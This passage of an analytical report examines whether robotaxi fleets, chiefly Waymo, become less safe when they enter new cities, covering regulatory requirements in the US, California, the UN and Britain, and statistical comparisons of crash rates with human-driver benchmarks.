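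The saving depends on the share staying at one in 100. The share plays the same role as k in the formula for offline errors, and it could change between cities for similar reasons. A near miss at 40 mph is more likely to end in an injury than one at 15 mph, so a city with faster roads could have fewer near misses and more injuries. But a near miss is much closer to a crash than an offline error is, because the whole driving stack has already acted and the other road user has usually reacted. The share therefore depends on fewer steps than k does.

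Waymo's prediction also uses driving data from earlier releases that engineers judge still relevant. It makes sense to use these millions of miles, but they can hide a problem in a new city. Suppose 95% of the miles come from old cities with a rate of 0.67, and 5% come from a new city where the true rate is 2. Simple pooling gives an estimate of about 0.74. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of data justify different degrees of confidence, but they don't explain how Waymo weights them. They also give rainfall as an example of a condition whose uncertainty affects the risk differently in two cities, which is one reason the Safety Board sets mileage city by city.

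### What regulators require when a service area grows

In the United States, the federal government does not approve driverless service city by city. Inside Global Tech (2026) noted in May that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. At the end of July, NHTSA began collecting comments on updated guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and differing local laws. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027. NHTSA can investigate and seek recalls after something goes wrong. It also requires crash reports, and has asked to renew that requirement for three years in a streamlined form.

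California requires much more. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, a company must amend its permit before it deploys in a new geographic area. The law firm Covington (2026) lists this as one of seven changes that require an amendment. The company must submit an updated safety case and test for at least 25,000 autonomous miles across the area and conditions where it intends to operate. For a first permit, the DMV requires 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

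Driving 25,000 miles provides little statistical evidence about injury crash rates. If the fleet has no injury crash over that distance, the upper bound on its rate is 120 per million miles, about 32 times the average human benchmark. Even a fleet with ten times the human rate would have a 39% chance of having no injury crashes. An amendment can also cover several cities at once, so each city may get only part of the mileage. The requirement makes sense as a check that the company has driven the area and encountered its common problems, but the safety case has to supply the rest of the argument that the service is safe.

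The California DMV's rules require the safety case to cover "artificial intelligence safety" and allow the department to consult outside experts, but they set no minimum accuracy for detection or prediction. The DMV also collects data on hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles, and it can restrict a fleet's size, area or hours. Publishing the hard-braking data, broken down by city and mileage, would let outsiders compare cities early without relying on the company's simulator.

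In California, a company needs approval from the Public Utilities Commission as well as the DMV before it can charge for driverless rides. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) covers Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, which the DMV approved in November 2025. Waymo then submitted an updated passenger safety plan, and the commission asked for more detail about children riding alone and about service disruptions. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can drive safely. They approved the plan in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision, without testing how well the cars drove in San Diego.

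A UN forum adopted rules for automated driving in June 2026 that will soon give other countries a common framework. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind. Carmakers must show through a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. They also require a maker to describe the operational design domain, including its geographic limits (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A maker would presumably have to return to the approving authority before adding a city outside those limits.

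The binding version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. It will not bind the United States, which belongs to a parallel agreement under which each country decides whether to adopt the rules. NHTSA requested comments on the parallel agreement's version in January (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

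Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard. A permit for a passenger service specifies the areas where the company may operate. A service that resembles a taxi or minicab also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. San Diego asked for a similar say over robotaxis but didn't get it.

### Using accuracy drops to decide where to test

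Accuracy drops could be useful before launch even if they cannot forecast a crash rate. A forecast requires k to stay the same between cities, but drops that are only slightly better than guesswork could still help a company decide where to send its test cars.

Suppose a city has 20 districts, one of which contains something that the software handles badly once in every 10,000 miles driven there. If the company spreads 25,000 test miles evenly, it has a 12% chance of encountering the problem. Driving half the miles in the four districts with the largest accuracy drops, and spreading the other half over the remaining 16, raises the chance to 27% if the problem is in one of the four and lowers it to 8% if it isn't. This split is more likely to find the problem than an even one if the four districts include it more than 22% of the time. Four districts chosen at random would include it 20% of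 the time.

Accuracy drops also show up quickly. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians at home and 4% in the new city, it will miss about 40 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians there instead of 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The company has to pay for labelling, but only for a small number of recordings. It should score the model before training it on those streets, or keep some streets out of the training data, so that memorisation doesn't inflate the score.

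For local validation, engineers would need separate figures for districts, types of road user and times of day, because a single average for the whole city would be almost useless. They should also count misses close to the car's path separately from missed parked cars in the distance. If most of the extra misses were cyclists after dark, the company could schedule more supervised night driving along cycle routes and simulate similar scenes.

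The main danger is that a company might test less in a district because its accuracy drop is small. Detection scores leave out hazards such as an extended stop arm or a flooded road, so that district can still be dangerous. The size of the drop is therefore more useful for deciding where to add testing than where to cut it. This is why the company in the example keeps half its miles for the other 16 districts.

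A company could use data it already collects to test whether real accuracy drops identify the riskier districts better than guesswork. It could rank the districts by accuracy drop before supervised driving begins, then rank them again by the number of takeovers per mile that, in simulation, would have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened. With 20 districts, the correlation between the two rankings would have to reach about 0.45 to stand out from chance.

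## What crash records show after fleets enter new cities

Once a fleet drives without specialists at the wheel, its crashes are the most direct evidence of whether it is safe in a new city. To calculate a crash rate, outsiders also need to know how far the fleet drove. Waymo publishes its driverless miles for each of its main cities. Other companies don't, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

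### Waymo's record in five cities

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It began limited operation in Austin in 2024 and employee rides in Atlanta in January 2025. If unfamiliar cities made its cars crash more, Austin and Atlanta should have higher crash rates in Waymo's figures through June 2026.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Injury crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark |
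|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.74 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.12 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.93 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.33 to 1.67 | 6.44 |
| All five | 271.3 | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |

Multiplying Waymo's rates by its mileage gives the crash counts, and the intervals follow from the counts.

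The newer cities don't have unusually high crash rates. Austin's rate is the lowest of the five, and Atlanta's is slightly below Los Angeles's. Even the upper end of Atlanta's interval is about a quarter of the local human benchmark.

Waymo's crash rate in Los Angeles is about 1.5 times its rate in Phoenix, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large with so many crashes. The rate evidently varies even between familiar cities, so a somewhat higher rate in a new city would not prove that the software drives worse on unfamiliar streets.

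### How Waymo adjusts the human benchmark

Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes the human crash rate as harder to establish than Waymo's. People don't report all their crashes, and crashes are far more common per mile in downtown San Francisco than in suburban Phoenix. Robotaxis drive mostly in the busier parts of a city because that is where their passengers want to go.

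Waymo (2025) therefore divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the fleet's own driving:

benchmark = Σ wᵢ × (human crashes in cell i / human miles in cell i)

where wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles that fall in cell i.

Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and drive 10% of their miles downtown. Their city-wide rate is 2.6. If a fleet drives 40% of its miles downtown, the human benchmark weighted to match is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. A fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers when compared with the city-wide rate, but better when compared with the weighted benchmark.

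In data through July 2024, this weighting raised Waymo's injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84. The allowance for unreported injury crashes, which divides by 0.68, raises the benchmark by another 47%. Removing both adjustments would cut the current benchmark from 3.77 to about 2, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 66% below it.

Waymo still can't adjust the human benchmark for time of day, which matters because crash rates are higher late at night, since the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes old cars. CleanTechnica's Zachary Shahan, in *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, suggested that Waymo's figures might look less impressive against new cars with modern safety features. Waymo cites a study that made this comparison using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's fleet had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall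 and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

### Why two studies disagree about Austin

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study from July 2026, is the main outside check on Waymo's figures. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

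Much of the work was deciding which crashes to count, because federal rules required robotaxi companies to report minor collisions that few private drivers would report. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* describes how the researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, and then to the 736 that were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Three researchers read the reports, and at least two had to agree on whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They judged 159 crashes reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

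Those 64 crashes occurred over almost 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, based on 900,509 crashes over about 222 billion miles.

The Austin result differs from Waymo's because almost everything about the comparison differs.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Data end | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Driverless miles in Austin | 0.56 million | 21.1 million |
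| Crashes counted | Those an ordinary driver would report to police | Those with any reported injury |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes per mile in the region | Injury crashes, weighted by location and raised for under-reporting |
| Waymo compared with human drivers | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The small number of miles matters most in the Austin comparison, which covers only 555,000. At the study's average human rate, drivers would have had 2.3 crashes over that distance, so the comparison must rest on a handful of Waymo crashes. A fleet with Waymo's overall rate of 1.28 would have two or more crashes over the same distance about 16% of the time, and two would put it close to the average human rate. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* puts the Austin result in its headline, although the article mentions the small sample. The IIHS figure covers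 less than 3% of the miles Waymo has now driven in Austin.

The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The difference in which crashes are counted probably explains part of the gap. Waymo says California's police data systematically omit crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers look safer in a count of all police-reported crashes. But Los Angeles is also in California, and the reduction there was 71%. The human rate of 4.06 is total crashes divided by total miles, with no extra weight for the districts where robotaxis drive most. The lack of weighting may matter more in San Francisco.

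Waymo stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its website in June 2025, partly because of the problem with California's data, but it still includes the figures in its downloads. Critics could reasonably want this less flattering measure on the main page too.

For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer across its four cities, and Waymo reports 82% fewer across its five. This agreement is reassuring because IIHS judged the crash reports itself and used a different benchmark. Both studies still depend on Waymo to report its crashes and mileage honestly. Teoh and Kidd of IIHS had also earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist of good practice for such comparisons.

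### Atlanta's small numbers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers 7.14 million miles across three cities, fewer than the 8.6 million in Atlanta alone. But Atlanta's injury rate is based on only seven crashes, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.33 to 1.67 per million miles. If the true rate were 0.33, seven or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.67, seven or fewer would be equally rare.

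That is precise enough to show that Waymo's injury crash rate in Atlanta is below the human benchmark of 6.44, but not whether the fleet is as safe there as in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where its combined rate is 0.68. Waymo's true rate in Atlanta could be half of 0.68 or more than double. If it were exactly double, the expected number of crashes would be about 12, with a 10% chance of seven or fewer.

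The Atlanta data are even weaker evidence on serious injuries. Waymo has had no crash there that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. The chance of none at the human rate is e^(−1.9), or about 15%. Waymo drew attention to this result in June 2026, when the expected number was only 1.2 and the chance of none was 30%. Austin provides better evidence, with equivalent figures of 3.6 expected crashes and a 3% chance of none.

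Based on Waymo's figures, its cars have had three crashes with a serious injury or death across all five cities, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. The count was also three through September 2025, when the fleet had driven 127 million miles, and it has not risen in the 144 million miles since. At the earlier rate, the fleet would have had 3.4 more such crashes over those miles, and the chance of having none was about 3%. The cars may have improved, but some recent crashes may still be missing, because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity. Such a delay would lead to the largest undercount in the newest cities, because more of their miles are recent.

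Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to compare them with the human rate.

### The first months in Austin and Atlanta

A drop in accuracy between cities should do the most harm just after launch, before engineers have fixed the local problems. Waymo publishes cumulative totals, but subtracting each release's totals from the next gives the crashes in each quarter. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported the release that added detailed results for Austin. Waymo listed 6.3 million miles there at the time, and later releases extend the data through December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026.

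| City and period | Miles (millions) | New injury crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, launch to September 2025 | 6.3 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Austin, October to December 2025 | 4.4 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Austin, January to March 2026 | 5.1 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Austin, April to June 2026 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Atlanta, launch to March 2026 | 5.4 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Atlanta, April to June 2026 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.62 |

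In both cities the crash rate was lowest in the most recent quarter, which is consistent with the fleet learning, but there were too few crashes to show that it was. If Austin's 11 crashes had fallen at random over its 21 million miles, there would have been nearly a one in five chance of at least one of the four periods having no crashes. Airbag deployments in Austin followed a different pattern, with one up to September 2025, three in the next quarter, none in the quarter after that and one in the last.

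The first period in Austin is also too long to show what happened at launch. IIHS counted 555,000 miles for the fleet there by the end of 2024, and EVMagz gives 3.22 million by June 2025. If the true rate was 3 injury crashes per million miles for the first 500,000 miles and 0.5 after that, we would expect 1.5 + 2.9 = 4.4 crashes by September 2025, and Waymo had four. A sixfold rise in risk just after launch would therefore not show up in these data.

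According to Waymo's release notes, the company had no reported crashes of any kind in Atlanta through March 2025, but its fleet there had also driven too little for a comparison. The city's crash rates first appeared in June 2026, about 17 months after employee rides began.

A city's figures can also change because the fleet starts driving on different roads. In San Francisco, the rate fell from 0.88 through September 2025 to 0.48 over the next nine months. In that time, Waymo connected its service area across the Bay Area. The local human benchmark also fell, from 7.91 to 6.71, so some of the improvement probably came from easier streets.

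### Rear-end crashes and cautious driving

Front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, 169 of them front-to-rear. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total but only a sixth of the human total because Waymo has reduced nearly every other kind of crash by much more. Waymo had 41% fewer front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers would have had.

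If needless braking is part of the reason, a drop in detection accuracy could make these crashes more common in a new city.

IIHS counted rear-end crashes separately by which vehicle struck the other. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. If Waymo's braking provoked more rear-end crashes than human driving does, the second figure should have been an increase. Cautious driving may still cause some crashes, because a fleet that never braked without reason might have been hit even less often, but it seems to prevent more crashes than it causes.

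The comparison leaves out crashes between other cars that cautious driving could cause, such as when a Waymo brakes sharply and the two cars behind it collide with each other. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, because police data on human drivers follow the same rule.

The problem does not appear to have grown as the fleet has expanded. Through September 2025, Waymo had 42% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Over the next nine months, it had 44 such crashes, 53% fewer than the roughly 93 human drivers would have had. The downloadable data break crashes down by type and city, so a researcher could check whether front-to-rear crashes are more common in the newer cities, although the counts would be small.

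### Do the crash rates show a cross-city drop?

Waymo had 18 injury crashes in 29.7 million miles in Austin and Atlanta, or 0.61 per million miles, compared with 0.68 in its three older cities. The newer cities' rate was 0.89 times the older cities' rate, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.4. On this evidence, the overall injury-crash rate did not double when Waymo moved to newer cities.

The newer cities might be easier to drive in, which would hide a loss of performance. The human benchmark can serve as a rough measure of difficulty. In the three older cities, Waymo's injury crashes came to 18% of the human benchmark. At that percentage, the fleet would have had about 23 injury crashes in Austin and Atlanta, but it had 18. This adjustment is crude because Waymo's rate doesn't follow the benchmark closely. The human rate is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's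 is only 1.2 times as high.

A more serious difficulty is that other people cause many of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor. A worse detector won't make other drivers run into a waiting Waymo more often, so those crashes would continue at the same rate and dilute any change. Suppose that four in five injury crashes have nothing to do with the fleet's own errors. If the crashes it does cause become m times as frequent in a new city, then

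new rate / old rate = 0.8 + 0.2 × m

Suppose a fleet drives a fifth of its miles in new cities. If its crash rate there is twice its rate elsewhere, its overall rate rises by only 20%. If the rate there is three times as high, the overall rate rises by 40%, which would still be compatible with the data from Austin and Atlanta. The overall rate would double only if the crash rate in the new cities were six times the rate elsewhere.

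Looking only at crashes with pedestrians would avoid some of this dilution, but there are too few of them. Waymo has had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles. That rate implies 0.8 in Austin and Atlanta together. If the cars were three times as likely to hit pedestrians there, the expected number would be 2.3, and there would still be a 10% chance of none. The crash data are therefore too sparse to show whether Waymo's cars detect pedestrians less reliably in the newer cities.

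Some failures don't appear in crash data. Austin has the lowest injury-crash rate of the five cities, even though Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses there.

### Missing cities and missing scores

Waymo also launches only where its own tests suggest that the cars are safe, so crash records leave out the cities where tests stopped a launch. Suppose a company considers ten cities. In five its injury-crash rate would be 0.7 per million miles, the same as at home, and in the other five it would be 2.1. If testing stops the launch in four of the cities with the higher rate, the company launches in six, and its average rate there is 0.93. An outsider would conclude that entering a new city raises the crash rate by a third, although launching in all ten would have doubled it.

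This kind of selection is good for passengers, since validation is meant to stop dangerous launches. But it means crash rates after launch reflect both the accuracy drop and the company's response to it. A company with weaker validation might have a very different crash record after the same drop.

The cities in the record are also fairly similar. None gets much snow, and traffic keeps right in all of them. The figures compare Waymo with human drivers only on surface streets, although Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) says passengers could already use freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

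Waymo's published crash rates omit the cities it entered in 2026 because the company shows rates only where it has enough miles for a statistical comparison. By August, Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston, and was also operating in Nashville. The mileage requirement is a sensible way to avoid misleading rates, but it excludes the cities where an effect of unfamiliar streets would be easiest to find.

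Pooling different software versions is a smaller problem than it used to be, because more than half of the 271 million miles were driven after September 2025. In the four cities with earlier figures, the injury-crash rate was 0.74 per million miles through September 2025 and 0.60 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. But a company may install several releases in the nine months after September 2025, and a fault in one would barely affect the average.

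CleanTechnica quoted Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, as saying that the consistency of Waymo's results across cities helps support its conclusions. The consistency does support the comparison with human drivers, which holds in every city and under quite different assumptions. It is much weaker evidence about offline accuracy, because Waymo publishes no detection or prediction scores by city. Offline accuracy may have barely fallen in Austin and Atlanta, or it may have fallen a lot while maps, other sensors and local testing compensated for the extra errors. In the formula R = k × C, the crash data give a rough value for R in each city but not for k or C.

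Even with offline scores, five cities would provide little evidence, because only a perfect match between their rankings by accuracy drop and by crash rate would be distinguishable from chance.

### Fleets without published mileage

For other fleets, outsiders usually have crash counts but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for the remaining companies between July 2021 and December 2024. If Zoox had driven 2 million miles in that period, its rate would be 5 crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 4.06, but if it had driven 10 million, its rate would be 1. Zoox's more recent total of 3 million miles covers a different period, so it can't be used to calculate this rate.

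Tesla's record shows how much can go wrong when people estimate missing numbers. Tesla launched a small service in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars, and reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the fleet's mileage at about 700,000 paid miles through November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Fortune compared this with one every 500,000 miles for the average American driver and concluded that Tesla's cars crashed eight times as often.

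The figure for human drivers appears to count each crash once, however many vehicles are involved. Waymo points out that there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it is fairer to compare it with the human rate of about one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles, which reduces the factor from eight to about five.

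The human figure also covers only police-reported crashes. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as IIHS found for driverless fleets in general, Tesla would have three such crashes, or about 4 per million miles, which is close to the human rate in the IIHS study. Tesla's share is probably higher than 22%, because federal rules stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes just before its service began. Depending on the assumptions, the fleet's crash rate could be about the same as that of human drivers or several times higher.

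Neither figure is a driverless crash rate. The monitors presumably prevented some crashes that the software alone would have had. In March 2026 Electrek reported that Tesla had about 35 cars in Austin, that only one operated without a monitor, and that the company still published no mileage data. Without separate mileage for supervised and driverless cars, outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's crash rate changes when it removes the monitors or enters another city.

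In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to make every fleet report its monthly mileage by location. It also asked for a single up-to-date record of each crash, because reading and sorting the reports by hand won't be practical as fleets grow. With monthly mileage, researchers could calculate a crash rate for a fleet's first weeks in each city. Waymo's quarterly totals are too coarse for this, and other companies' records don't allow it at all.
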